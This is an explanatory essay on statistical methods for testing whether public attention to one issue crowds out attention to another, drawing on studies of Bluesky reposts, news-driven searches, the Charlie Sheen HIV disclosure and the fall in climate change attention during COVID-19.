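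Zeros are a practical problem because zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually replace it with a small number, and for a rare search term the result can depend on which number they choose. If a term goes from 0 to 5 on the chart, the rise is tenfold if the zero becomes 0.5 and a hundredfold if it becomes 0.05. Small counts are also unreliable. Lovell and colleagues note that counts of 1 and 2 have the same ratio as counts of 1,000 and 2,000, although they carry different information.

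A single ratio also does not show which of several other issues lost attention. In *Dynamic Pie*, Philips, Rutherford and Whitten (2016) criticise political scientists' habit of comparing one category with all the others combined, and propose a way to model trade-offs among several categories over time.

### A new war in counts and shares

The Bluesky study by Kalashi and colleagues gives both counts and shares for the same users. It covers reposts of 91.0 million English-language posts. The researchers chose reposts because they reasoned that reposting is deliberate and much more common than writing new posts. They divided the data into four time windows. The first two run from 1 September 2025 to 27 February 2026, before the Iran war. The third starts with the outbreak of the war, and the fourth runs from 29 May to 26 August.

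A language model, Gemma 4, assigned each post to one of five categories: the new war, Israel–Palestine, Russia–Ukraine, other politics or non-political subjects. One person then labelled 239 of the posts without seeing the model's answers. After weighting to match the whole dataset, the estimated accuracy was 97.1%, with a 95% interval from 92.7% to 99.8%. The model did worst on the new war, where the person agreed with 33 of 38 labels. Because each post belongs to only one category, such errors can look like a trade-off. If the model labels a post about Gaza as being about the new war, the count for the new war is one too high and the count for Israel–Palestine is one too low.

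Gaps in the data collection left 89 days in the window before the outbreak and 86 in the window after it. The count for an issue with constant daily attention would therefore fall by about 3%, but its share would not change.

Kalashi and colleagues divided users into 15 groups by how much they had reposted just before the war and how much of it was political. Within each group, they correlated the change in reposts about the new war with the change in reposts about other subjects. These are the results for users with at least 70 reposts in the window before the war, at least 60% of them political:

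| Subject compared with the new war | Correlation of changes in counts | Correlation of changes in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Israel–Palestine | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Russia–Ukraine | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| Other politics | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| Non-political subjects | 0.24 | −0.22 |
| Everything except the new war | 0.10 | −1.00 |

None of the counts shows a clear trade-off. In all 15 groups, the count for everything else correlated positively with the count for the new war, from about 0.10 to 0.87. When attention is measured in shares, other politics and non-political subjects appear to shrink as the war's share grows. But the −1.00 in the last row is true by definition, because the share of everything else is one minus the war's share. The shares can still show which subjects the loss came from, and almost none of it came from Israel–Palestine.

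The fourth window gives a reason to doubt that the war caused other politics to lose so much attention. The average user's share of reposts about other politics had fallen by 3.90 percentage points at the outbreak. Over the next three months, the war's share fell by 1.73 points, but other politics lost another 0.51 points while non-political subjects gained 2.43. If the war had been displacing other politics, we would expect other politics to regain some of its share. Perhaps users were losing interest in politics generally.

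Competition is more plausible among people who had already been reposting about Russia and Ukraine. That conflict's share of their reposts fell by 0.89 points when the new war broke out and recovered by 0.30 points as attention to the new war faded. For 86.1% of them, the mix of subjects they reposted changed more across the outbreak than between the two earlier windows, compared with 42.6% of all users.

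Among users who were active in the first three windows, the study's regression predicts the change in a user's count of reposts about the new war from changes in the other four categories, both at the outbreak and in the period before. These predictors explain 31.1% of the variation. The coefficients are 2.166 for Israel–Palestine, 0.196 for Russia–Ukraine, −0.046 for other politics and close to zero for non-political subjects. With the other predictors held constant, 100 additional reposts about other politics were associated with about five fewer about the new war.

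The new war is the supposed cause in the distraction claim but the outcome in the regression. The coefficient of 2.166 therefore does not estimate how much attention Israel–Palestine gains from each extra repost about the war.

### Reallocation and newly active users

A surge in attention to A can combine reallocation from other issues with the activation of new people. If $a_{u1}$ and $a_{u2}$ are the numbers of posts about A by user $u$ before and after a surge, the total change is

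$$\Delta A = \sum_{\text{stayed}} (a_{u2} - a_{u1}) + \sum_{\text{joined}} a_{u2} - \sum_{\text{left}} a_{u1}.$$

Suppose the 1,000 extra posts about existential risk in the example all came from people who had never posted about AI. The share of AI posts about present harms would have fallen just as far, even though none of these people had replaced posts about present harms with posts about existential risk. Their posts could still have crowded out posts about present harms in other people's feeds, but a count of posts wouldn't show this.

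On Bluesky, the group of users who reposted mainly about the new war grew more than tenfold at the outbreak. Some had switched from another conflict, and others were newly active. Kalashi and colleagues count users as newly active if they went from fewer than three reposts about the three conflicts in one window to at least three in the next. They call this activation substantial but do not estimate how much of the growth came from it.

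"Newly active" users are also new only to reposting about the conflicts. They may have been reposting about Congress or football every day, and may have cut back on that to follow the new war. That change would count as activation in a study of wars but as reallocation in a study of all reposts. The regression includes only people who were active in all of the first three windows, so it can't describe people who joined Bluesky because of the war.

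### Why following the same users is not enough

Comparing users with their own past removes lasting differences between them, such as a general interest in politics, but not the effects of changes in their lives. Suppose a user makes 10 reposts about issue A and 20 about issue B in one window. She then has more free time and doubles her activity, to 20 and 40. If many users do this, changes in the number of reposts about A and B will be strongly correlated, although attention to neither issue affected attention to the other.

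The same thing can hide crowding out. If A did take some of her attention from B, she might have made 30 reposts about B instead of 40. Her count for B would still have risen by 10, even though A reduced it by 10. So the positive correlations between counts on Bluesky are weak evidence against crowding out. Switching to shares removes the general rise in activity but brings back the constraint that when one share rises, at least one other must fall.

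The regression partly addresses this problem by holding changes in other subjects constant. But a user who became more interested in the Middle East would still repost more about both the new war and Israel–Palestine. Kalashi and colleagues do not claim a causal effect.

### Matching the unit to the question

A researcher should decide what would count as a loss for issue B, and choose the unit from that:

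| Question | Unit |
|---|---|
| Do people give B less attention than they otherwise would? | Number of posts about B, and of distinct users who post about it |
| Does B become less prominent on the network or in searches? | Share of all posts or searches |
| Does the balance between A and B change? | Share of posts on the two issues, or the log-ratio of B to A |

The distraction claim is usually that attention to B falls when attention to A rises, so counts are the natural unit for testing it, along with the number of people using the network. The balance between A and B shifts whenever A grows faster than B, so a shift alone is not evidence that A crowded out B.

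If a share must be used in place of a count, the total should exclude A. In the example, present harms rise from 200 of 9,900 posts to 220 of 9,920, or from 2.02% to 2.22%, which is close to the true rise of 10%. Google Trends data rarely need this correction, because A is usually a tiny part of all searches. Growth in total searches is a bigger concern. The total may change little over a few weeks, but over several years it can grow enough that B's share falls while the number of searches for B rises.

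## Adjusting for the news cycle

News that changes attention to two issues at once can bias a comparison between them, whether a researcher counts posts or calculates each issue's share of posts. Two equations show how large the error can be.

### The bias from a common cause

Let $N$ be the amount of relevant news in a week, and suppose that

$$A = cN + u, \qquad B = bA + dN + v.$$

Here $b$ is the effect of A on B, which the researcher wants to know, and $c$ and $d$ are the effects of news on attention to A and B. The terms $u$ and $v$ include everything else that affects A and B, and they have to be unrelated to the news and to each other.

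A simple regression of B on A estimates $\text{Cov}(A,B)/\text{Var}(A)$. From the second equation, $\text{Cov}(A,B) = b\,\text{Var}(A) + d\,\text{Cov}(A,N)$. From the first, $\text{Cov}(A,N) = c\,\text{Var}(N)$ and $\text{Var}(A) = c^2\,\text{Var}(N) + \text{Var}(u)$. The slope is therefore

$$b + \frac{dc\,\text{Var}(N)}{c^2\,\text{Var}(N) + \text{Var}(u)}.$$

Economists call the second term omitted variable bias. *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) gives the general version, in which the bias equals the slope of the outcome on the missing variable, with the supposed cause held constant, times the slope of the missing variable on the supposed cause.

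Suppose the true effect is −0.2, so that each extra unit of attention to A reduces attention to B by 0.2 units. If $c$ and $d$ are both 1, and $N$, $u$ and $v$ all have a variance of 1, the slope is −0.2 + 0.5, or +0.3. The positive slope suggests spillover, even though attention to A is crowding out attention to B.

The bias has the same sign as $dc$. If coverage of A displaces coverage of B, $d$ is negative. With $d = -1$ and no true effect, the slope is −0.5, so the effect of a busy news day looks like crowding out. If an election draws attention away from both issues, $c$ and $d$ are both negative and the bias is positive.

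### Controlling for an imperfect measure of news

Adding $N$ to the regression solves the problem in this model, because the regression then compares weeks with the same amount of news. But researchers have only a count of articles or broadcasts, which roughly measures $N$, the news that reached people. Statisticians describe such a measure by its reliability, which *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates* (2017) defines as the variance of the true quantity divided by the variance of the measure. If half of a measure's variance is noise, its reliability is 0.5.

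In the first example, controlling for a measure $M$ that is half noise gives a coefficient on $A$ of +0.13, which still has the wrong sign because attention to A contains information about the news that $M$ missed. With these variances, the best linear estimate of the news $N$ from $A$ and $M$ is $(A + M)/3$, so the coefficient on $A$ still includes a third of the effect of news on B.

| True effect of A on B | Effect of news on B | Estimate with no control | With a control that is half noise | With a perfect control |
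|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +1 | +0.30 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.33 | 0 |
| +0.2 | −1 | −0.30 | −0.13 | +0.20 |

In the first row, the estimate is negative only when the reliability exceeds 0.75. Even at 0.9, the estimate is −0.11, about half the true effect. A longer series doesn't reduce this bias. In a simulation from *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the bias left by a noisy control stayed at the same level as the sample grew.

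A noisy control is usually better than none. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) shows that such a control reduces bias in several realistic settings, provided its measurement errors do not depend on the supposed cause or the outcome.

Several noisy controls are better than one. In the example, adding a second measure that is also half noise brings the estimate down to +0.05, and a third brings it to zero. Two measures can remove the bias completely if their covariance is used to estimate how much of each is real news. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) develops such a method, using one measurement to adjust the outcome and another to adjust the supposed cause. This works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Two newspaper archives would both understate the coverage of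 a story that spreads mainly through podcasts, so their errors would be related.

Noise in the measure of attention to A causes a different error: it pulls estimates towards zero. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures attention to events by views of their Wikipedia articles, points out that readers can divide between related articles, such as one on a killing and one on the protests that followed. In the example, noise with a variance of 1 would give an estimate of −0.1 instead of −0.2, even with a perfect control for news.

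### Where to get measures of news

The GDELT Project is a free database of online news from around the world that covers 65 languages and updates every 15 minutes. *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States* (Tizzoni, Panisson and colleagues, 2020) used it to find 112,706 articles from 2016 that mentioned both the Zika virus and the United States. GDELT's software assigns themes and places to articles and can get them wrong, so a sample of the articles is worth reading.

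A GDELT query for articles returns at most 250, too few for heavily covered subjects such as the war studied in *Measuring the Gap Between Media Coverage and Public Information Demand* (2026). Researchers can split the request into short periods. They also have to decide whether to count every copy of the same news agency story. Counting the story once makes sense for measuring what reporters produced, but a measure of what the public saw should usually keep the copies, because each outlet that prints the story has its own readers.

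Media Cloud, an open archive run by academic researchers, makes it easier to choose which outlets to search, such as only national newspapers. It can also show matching stories as a share of all stories, which guards against mistaking growth in the archive for growth in coverage.

Researchers can measure television coverage by searching the captions of American news programmes in the Internet Archive's TV News Archive. Tizzoni and colleagues found 23,855 mentions of "Zika" there, on 64 stations. Including television is worth the extra work because, in their data, television mentions alone accounted for 61% of the variation in weekly views of Zika articles on Wikipedia, compared with 52% for online news alone.

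The regression should include a measure of the week's biggest other stories as well as coverage of A and B, because the election in the earlier example is about neither issue. It should also include indicators for the day of the week, public holidays and the time of year, since people who look things up at work will search less for both issues on a Sunday.

A study of posts also needs a measure of total activity on the network, excluding posts about A. But a surge of attention to A can raise this total by bringing people onto the network, so the number of posts about a topic unrelated to either issue, such as cooking, is a safer measure of how much time people have.

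### How strongly news drives attention

American searches about Ebola in 2014 are unusually easy to separate from illness, because the country had only four confirmed cases by the end of October and almost nobody who searched for symptoms had the disease. *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear* (Towers, Afzal and colleagues, 2015) compared six weeks of searches and tweets with the number of Ebola videos that Fox News and MSNBC published each day. A model in which the videos prompt searches and tweets, and people then lose interest, accounted for 65% to 76% of the variation. It implied that one video led to about 22,000 searches for "Ebola" when people had not yet begun to lose interest.

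In the Zika study, television and online news together accounted for 63% of the variation in Wikipedia views, and adding past coverage raised this to 76%. The number of Zika cases accounted for almost none of the variation. Attention rose and fell at the same time across the states, although the risk of infection was much higher in the South.

*Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in Italy, Britain, the United States and Canada. News volume alone accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in Reddit comments and Wikipedia views about the pandemic. But attention fell sharply after its peak while coverage stayed high, so controlling only for the current week's news would overestimate attention in later weeks. If the public tires of A and B at about the same time, this control will leave a shared decline that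 looks like spillover. Adding past coverage as a second control reduces this problem, and it improved the fit in all four countries.

These percentages describe how closely news and attention move together, which can differ from how much news affects attention. When the World Health Organization declared an emergency over Zika in February 2016, some people would have looked it up even if their newspaper had not covered it. Better evidence comes from an experiment that randomised when outlets published stories. According to *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, the stories increased Twitter discussion of the policy areas they covered by about 63% of a normal day's volume.

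The figures also concern news about a single issue. If Zika is issue A, an article about Zika affects $c$ in the formula, but it biases the estimate only if it also changes attention to issue B. The bias depends on how much of the news affects attention to both issues, so it should be larger for two harms of AI than for AI and Zika.

### How far attention drives news

The equations above assume that news affects attention but not the reverse. Towers and colleagues found no significant evidence that Ebola searches or tweets predicted the next day's videos. Other studies have found effects in both directions.

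Gravino, Prevedello and colleagues (2021) studied Italian news and Google searches for six popular keywords from December 2019 to August 2020 in *Assessing disinformation through the dynamics of supply and demand*. For four of the keywords, past searches did more to predict news than past news did to predict searches. For "coronavirus", though, the gain from adding searches was tiny, since the previous day's news alone accounted for 99.1% of the variation in news and a model with both accounted for 99.6%. Gravino, Prevedello and Brugnoli (2024) followed up with more keywords in *News ecosystem dynamics*, measuring news by what outlets posted on social media. Searches led news more often than the reverse on Facebook, but less often on Twitter.

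Kwak and colleagues compared news coverage of one country in another with the public's searches about it, for 37,056 pairs of countries. In 5,817 pairs, searches helped predict news but news didn't help predict searches. Only the reverse was true in 2,594 pairs, and each helped predict the other in 6,698. The researchers tried delays of one to fourteen days and kept the best, which would produce thousands of these predictive links by chance.

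Prediction is weak evidence of influence, since people may search for something they saw on television before newspapers print it. Studies of editors' decisions provide more direct evidence. *Audience Clicks and News Placement* followed three American online newspapers and found that clicks affected where editors later placed stories, increasingly so during the day. Sen and Yildirim (2015) found that an article's clicks influenced further coverage of the story, in different ways for hard and soft news. In an experiment, Lamot and Van Aelst confirmed that audience figures affect news decisions but described the influence as limited and dependent on circumstances. Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer, in *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media*, used the structure of the Twitter network to separate a story's popularity from its importance, and also concluded that popularity affects coverage.

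Some news coverage of an issue results from public attention to that issue, so a regression that controls for all of that coverage can remove part of the effect it is meant to measure.

### Controls that do damage

Suppose that when people look up issue A, editors respond by publishing more about A and less about issue B. In an invented example, each extra unit of attention to A reduces attention to B by 0.2 units directly and by another 0.2 through this change in coverage. The total effect is −0.4, but a regression that holds coverage constant will estimate only the direct effect, −0.2.

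The smaller figure may be what the researcher wants, since it leaves out the part of the effect that runs through news coverage. But controlling for coverage is still risky. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) warns that controlling for an intermediate step can create a new bias. If something else affects both coverage of A and attention to B, comparing weeks with equal coverage will create a false link between attention to A and attention to B.

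Researchers may be more tempted to control for general interest in a subject, but this can distort the results more. A study of attention to AI's existential risk and its present harms might control for interest in AI as a whole, because a popular new chatbot could raise attention to both. But attention to each issue also adds to general interest in AI. Suppose attention to A and attention to B are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and general interest is their sum plus noise that also has a variance of 1. A regression of B on A alone correctly gives a coefficient of zero. Controlling for general interest changes it to −0.5, which looks like crowding out. This happens only because, of two weeks with the same general interest, the one with more attention to A will tend to have less attention to B.

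A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a guide for physics education researchers, gives an example in which the true effect is 0.20 but controlling for a collider produces an estimate of −0.19.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a general rule against controlling for anything determined after the supposed cause. It recommends controlling for earlier variables that affect the cause, the outcome or both. *Regression and Causality* (2020) notes that the rule has exceptions, because a later variable can sometimes block a confounder without lying on the path from cause to outcome.

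Attention data are better adjusted with controls that are not themselves part of the public's reaction. For example, the release dates of new chatbots are a better control than searches for "AI", and the previous day's news coverage is better than the same day's. Earlier coverage still misses news that broke that day, and attention to A may have influenced it if the surge began several days before. When daily data are available, it makes sense to report the estimate with both kinds of control. If its sign changes, the direction of the apparent effect depends on which control is used.

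### Testing an issue that A could not affect

A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause could not affect but the same confounders could. If the supposed cause appears to affect it anyway, something is wrong with the method. *The health impact of Scotland's Baby Box Scheme* examined whether babies' exposure to tobacco smoke changed after Scotland began giving expectant parents a box of clothes, bedding and other essentials for the baby. Its negative controls were mothers' smoking status at their first maternity appointment and during pregnancy. The scheme was not expected to affect either, but both depend on mothers' own reports, as does much of the information on babies' exposure. A sudden change in either would point to a change in reporting or in smoking generally.

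In studies of attention, a third issue, C, can serve as the negative control. In the first example, suppose A does not affect C, and news affects C exactly as much as it affects B. A regression of C on A will still give +0.5, which is the bias. Subtracting it from the estimate of +0.3 for B gives the correct answer, −0.2. But if news affects C only half as much as it affects B, the regression gives +0.25 and the subtraction gives +0.05, which has the wrong sign. A negative control is therefore better at detecting bias than at correcting it.

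C is hard to choose because it should depend on the news in the same way as B, as *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) recommends, yet be unaffected by A. If attention is finite, a large enough issue could crowd out any other. A fall in attention to C during a war might therefore be real crowding out, and subtracting it would hide the same effect on B. The check works better when A is small. For example, a surge in searches for "AI extinction" is unlikely to noticeably change searches for electric car safety, although technology reporters cover both.

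*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) does something similar with nine issues. It identifies 48 peaks in news and 40 in Google searches, and compares companies' statements on the issue that peaked with their statements on the other eight. This comparison works only if none of the other issues peaks around the same time. A study of crowding out that used it would also have to assume that the peak did not draw attention away from the other issues, which is the question being studied.

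Timing provides another negative control. Tomorrow's attention to A can't affect today's attention to B, so if it helps predict today's B after accounting for today's A, a confounder is probably at work. Researchers have used future air pollution this way when studying how pollution affects health. In simulations reported in *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018), a method that used tomorrow's exposure and yesterday's outcome removed most of the bias, while controlling for yesterday's exposure removed less of it. But illness does not cause air pollution, whereas attention to B today might well change attention to A tomorrow, and the test would then suggest a confounder even if there were none.

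### Asking how strong a confounder would have to be

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a summary called the robustness value, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains. It is the share of the remaining variation in both the supposed cause and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. If $R^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in B that A explains, and $f^2 = R^2/(1-R^2)$, the robustness value is

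$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

The standard example is Hazlett's survey of refugees from Darfur, which found that people harmed in the violence were more in favour of peace. *confoundvis* (2026) reports a robustness value of 0.139, so a confounder that explained 13.9% of the remaining variation in both harm and attitudes could reduce the estimate to zero. One that explained 7.6% of both could make it statistically insignificant.

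Whether 13.9% is a lot depends on which confounders are plausible. In Darfur, gender affected both the violence people suffered and their attitudes, so it is a good benchmark. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) finds that a confounder as closely related to that violence as gender would not bring the estimate to zero, even if it explained all the remaining variation in attitudes.

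The false spillover of +0.3 does worse, with A explaining 10.7% of the variation in B and a robustness value of 0.29. News explains 50% of the variation in A and 33% of what remains in B, so it passes the threshold. A researcher with real data would not know these two figures but could look for a benchmark. Tizzoni and colleagues' 63% suggests that news can explain more than 29% of the variation in attention to an issue. That figure covers all news about Zika, and only news that affected both issues would count here, but it is high enough that a robustness value of 0.29 is not reassuring.

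An estimate with a high robustness value can still be wrong. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that most work on sensitivity analysis deals with unmeasured confounders, although other biases can be just as serious. For example, the regression that controls for general interest in AI gives a coefficient of −0.5 with a robustness value of 0.43, higher than that of the false spillover, even though A has no effect on B and there is no confounder.

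## Comparing attention before and after an event

A regression can adjust only for news that the researcher has measured. Researchers can instead compare attention to issue B before and after a moment when attention to issue A rose so suddenly that little else had time to change. They usually do this with an interrupted time series, which uses data from before that moment to estimate what attention to issue B would have been without the sudden rise.

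### How an interrupted time series works

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains the method using Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in indoor public places. The example uses monthly hospital admissions in Sicily for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, from 2002 to 2006.

Before looking at the outcome, the researcher chooses the date of the event, the period to study and the kind of change to look for. Attention to B might drop at once, decline gradually, or dip and recover, and each pattern needs a different model. Lopez Bernal and colleagues discourage choosing the model that best fits the outcome, because this makes it easier to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect. They expected admissions to drop at once because earlier research suggested that the acute dangers of passive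 smoking disappear soon after exposure ends. For attention, a dip and recovery is often a more sensible guess, and past surges in attention to A can show how long such surges usually last.

The period before the event has to be long enough to show the trend and any seasonal pattern, but including older data can make the comparison less accurate if the trend was different then.

The researcher then fits a line to the weeks before the event, extends it past the event, and measures how far the later data depart from it. The extended line is the counterfactual. A segmented regression does all of this in one equation:

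$$B_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $B_t$ is attention to B in week $t$, $T$ is the week of the event, $D_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. In an invented example, attention to B starts at 40 and rises by 0.5 a week for 20 weeks. When the event happens, attention to B drops by 10, then rises by 1 a week.

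| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Level at the start of the data | 40 |
| $\beta_1$ | Weekly trend before the event | +0.5 |
| $\beta_2$ | Change in level at the event | −10 |
| $\beta_3$ | Change in the weekly trend after the event | +0.5 |

The effect $k$ weeks after the event is $\beta_2 + \beta_3 k$, so it shrinks from −10 to −5 after ten weeks and disappears after twenty. Over those twenty weeks, attention to B averages 50, which is 5 lower than it would have been on the earlier trend. A simple comparison of averages would get the sign wrong and suggest spillover, because attention to B averages only 45 in the twenty weeks before the event.

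Some researchers multiply $D_t$ by $t$ instead of $t - T$. The fitted lines are the same, but $\beta_2$ then measures the gap between the pre-event and post-event lines at week 0, long before the event. In the example it would be −20, twice the real drop. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* points out that researchers have sometimes reported this number as the immediate effect. The general equation in Lopez Bernal and colleagues' tutorial also has this form, but this didn't affect their analysis of the smoking ban because it included no change in slope.

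In *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, the economist Nick Huntington-Klein describes a related error that arises when the outcome changes quickly after the event. He simulated American unemployment at the start of the pandemic with a jump of 10 percentage points. The coefficient for the jump was 10.7, because the regression extended the steep curve after the jump back to the last month before it. Attention can fall by half in a few days, so this error could be much larger in weekly data. Calculating the effect for the first week after the event, which is $\beta_2 + \beta_3$ in the equation above, corrects it.

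### Autocorrelation, seasons and other events

Neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other even after the researcher has removed the trend. This is autocorrelation, and the simplest model of it is

$$\varepsilon_t = \rho\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + w_t,$$

where $\rho$ is the part of one week's error that carries over to the next and $w_t$ is new random error. Ordinary regression treats every week as fresh evidence and therefore reports too small a margin of error. For an average over many weeks, the correct standard error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the factor is 2, and a year of weekly data is worth only 13 independent weeks.

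Several methods correct for autocorrelation. The Newey–West method keeps the ordinary regression estimates and adjusts their standard errors, while the Prais–Winsten method, which Cruvinel and colleagues suggest for search data, builds the autocorrelation into the regression. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 190 published series with six methods. An effect was statistically significant under one method but not another in 4% to 25% of comparisons, depending on which two methods were compared.

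Seasonal patterns can look like an effect of the event when the periods before and after it cover different months of the year. Climate change, for example, gets extra attention during the annual United Nations summit, which usually takes place in November. A study that compares October to March with April to September would include a summit in only one of the two periods. Adjusting for seasons requires at least a full year of data from before the event, and preferably several. In the smoking study, this adjustment changed the estimated fall in admissions only slightly, from 10.6% to 11.5%.

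None of this accounts for a second event at about the same time. If a new blood test for heart attacks had come into use across Sicily in January 2005, the regression's estimate for the smoking ban would have included the test's effect. A comparison series that the event under study did not affect can help, but overlapping events remain the method's main weakness for studying attention, because other stories are always in the news.

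### Searches after Charlie Sheen's HIV disclosure

On 17 November 2015, the actor Charlie Sheen said on American television that he was HIV-positive. UNC Hussman's *HIV awareness soars after Charlie Sheen’s disclosure of positive status* reports that American Google searches that included "HIV" were 417% higher than expected that day, with about 2.75 million more than on an average day. Searches about symptoms rose by 540%, searches about testing by 214% and searches for condoms by 75%. News reports that mentioned HIV rose by 265%, and 97% of them also mentioned Sheen.

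This case suits the method about as well as any could, because the event has an exact date, the response was immediate, and an error in estimating the trend could not produce a fivefold rise. World AIDS Day raises interest in HIV every year, but it does not explain the immediate response because it falls on 1 December, two weeks after the event.

Search data alone can't show whether people wanted to know about HIV or only about Charlie Sheen, so researchers later looked at sales of OraQuick, a home HIV test. Sales rose by 95% in the week of Sheen's disclosure (95% interval, 75% to 117%) and stayed high for four more weeks. In all, people bought 8,225 more kits than expected, about seven times the increase around World AIDS Day. Between April 2014 and April 2016, weekly sales had a correlation of 0.79 with searches about HIV testing. The searches reflected more than curiosity about Sheen,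 although people bought only about one extra kit for every 330 extra searches made on the first day.

These results concern one issue, so they don't show whether attention to HIV crowded out attention to another, such as terrorism. Gunmen had killed 130 people in Paris four days before the disclosure, and searches about the attacks would have been falling by 17 November even if Sheen had said nothing. A researcher comparing searches before and after the disclosure could easily attribute the fall to it. Fitting a trend line to the earlier searches would help little, because there would be only four days of data on a subject that had just peaked.

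### The extra assumption for a claim about two issues

Even a perfect trend line would leave another problem. An interrupted time series estimates the effect of an event, whereas the distraction claim is about the effect of attention. Suppose an event raises attention to A by $\Delta A$ and changes attention to B by $\Delta B$. If each unit of attention to A changes attention to B by $b$, then

$$\Delta B = b\,\Delta A + d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\Delta B}{\Delta A} = b + \frac{d}{\Delta A},$$

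where $d$ is everything the event does to B by other routes. The ratio equals $b$ only if $d$ is zero. In other words, the event must affect B only through attention to A.

For example, suppose a pandemic causes posts about it to rise by 1,000 a day and posts about climate change fall by 100 a day. The ratio of the change in climate posts to the change in pandemic posts is −0.1. But if the lockdown prevented climate marches, and people on those marches would have written 80 of the missing posts, then attention to the pandemic accounts for only 20, and the true effect is −0.02. The interrupted time series correctly estimates the loss of 100 posts in either case. More data on the two totals would not separate the 20 from the 80. The researcher would need to know about the marches.

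The assumption that an event changes little besides attention is most plausible for small events. A celebrity's illness mainly changes what people read, while a war or a pandemic also changes prices, work, travel and the plans of campaign groups. But a small event is also unlikely to change attention to another issue enough to be detectable.

### How far attention to climate change fell during the pandemic

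The most thorough before-and-after tests of the distraction claim concern COVID-19 and climate change. Three of them use different data from Twitter and Facebook, and all three show a large drop in attention to climate change.

*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) used Facebook's records of every link that Americans shared between August 2019 and December 2020. The researchers calculated the proportion of each day's links whose title or summary mentioned "climate change" or "global warming" in any of 21 languages.

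Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, counted nearly 19 million tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021 and related the daily number to new COVID-19 cases and deaths. Evensen and colleagues collected the table's British tweets alongside their survey.

| Study | Measure | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spisak and colleagues | Median daily share of Facebook links, United States | 0.25% (1 August 2019 to 23 March 2020) | 0.05% (24 March to 8 August 2020) | −80% |
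| Evensen and colleagues | Share of tweets with a British location | 0.145% (March 2019 to February 2020) | 0.064% (March to August 2020) | −56% |
| Smirnov and Hsieh | Tweets per year | 8.0 million (2019) | 5.6 million (2020), 5.3 million (2021) | −30%, −34% |

Part of the difference comes from the periods the studies cover. Smirnov and Hsieh's total for 2020 includes January and February, before the pandemic had changed daily life for most people outside Asia. Their figures are also counts, and more people used Twitter each day in 2020 and 2021 than in 2019, so the fall per user was larger than 30%. On Facebook, both the number of climate links and their share fell.

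Smirnov and Hsieh's way of collecting tweets probably understates the fall in posts about climate change. *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), a press release from Stony Brook University, names their software, which retrieves old posts from Twitter. It would miss posts that users had since deleted, and more of the older posts would be missing because users had had longer to delete them.

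In a fourth study, Sisco and colleagues measured attention to the virus as well as to climate change, terrorism, the economy and other threats in the United States, Italy and China. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, describes 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles collected daily for six cities from December 2019 to August 2020. When COVID-19 received more attention on Twitter or in the news, climate change and terrorism received less, and the economy and unemployment received more.

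### Whether 2019 was a fair baseline

These falls are measured from 2019, an unusual year for attention to climate change. According to CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects*, searches for "climate change" rose to levels not seen in years within days of the climate activist Greta Thunberg's speech to world leaders at the United Nations on 23 September. Huge school strikes also took place that month, and Australia's wildfires were in the news by the end of the year.

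Attention usually declines after such a peak. Jarić (2023) notes that public attention to climate change, environmental disasters and extinctions has been short-lived. Some of the fall in 2020 would therefore have happened without the pandemic. Spisak and colleagues' data began only eight weeks before Thunberg's speech, so they include no ordinary period for comparison. If climate change's share of links would have fallen to, say, 0.12% by spring without the pandemic, then the pandemic caused a fall of 58%, not 80%.

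Fitting a trend from the peak could cause the opposite error. If climate change's share of links had fallen from 0.40% in late September 2019 to 0.20% in late March 2020, a straight line through those points would reach zero in late September 2020. Any climate links after that date would then look like attention the pandemic had added. Because attention tends to drop quickly at first and then level off, a straight line from a recent peak is a poor counterfactual. It is more sensible to start the trend several years earlier.

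Two pieces of evidence suggest that the peak doesn't fully explain the decline. The University of Hamburg's Online Media Monitor, which collects tweets that contain phrases such as "climate change" and "global warming", showed that the subject was as prominent in the first months of 2020 as at the end of 2019. The steep decline came when attention to the virus rose. In Britain, the monthly share of tweets that contained "climate" ranged from 0.104% to 0.232% in the year before the pandemic, and from 0.054% to 0.085% between March and August 2020. Each of those pandemic months was below the lowest month of the previous year, and their average was 38% below it.

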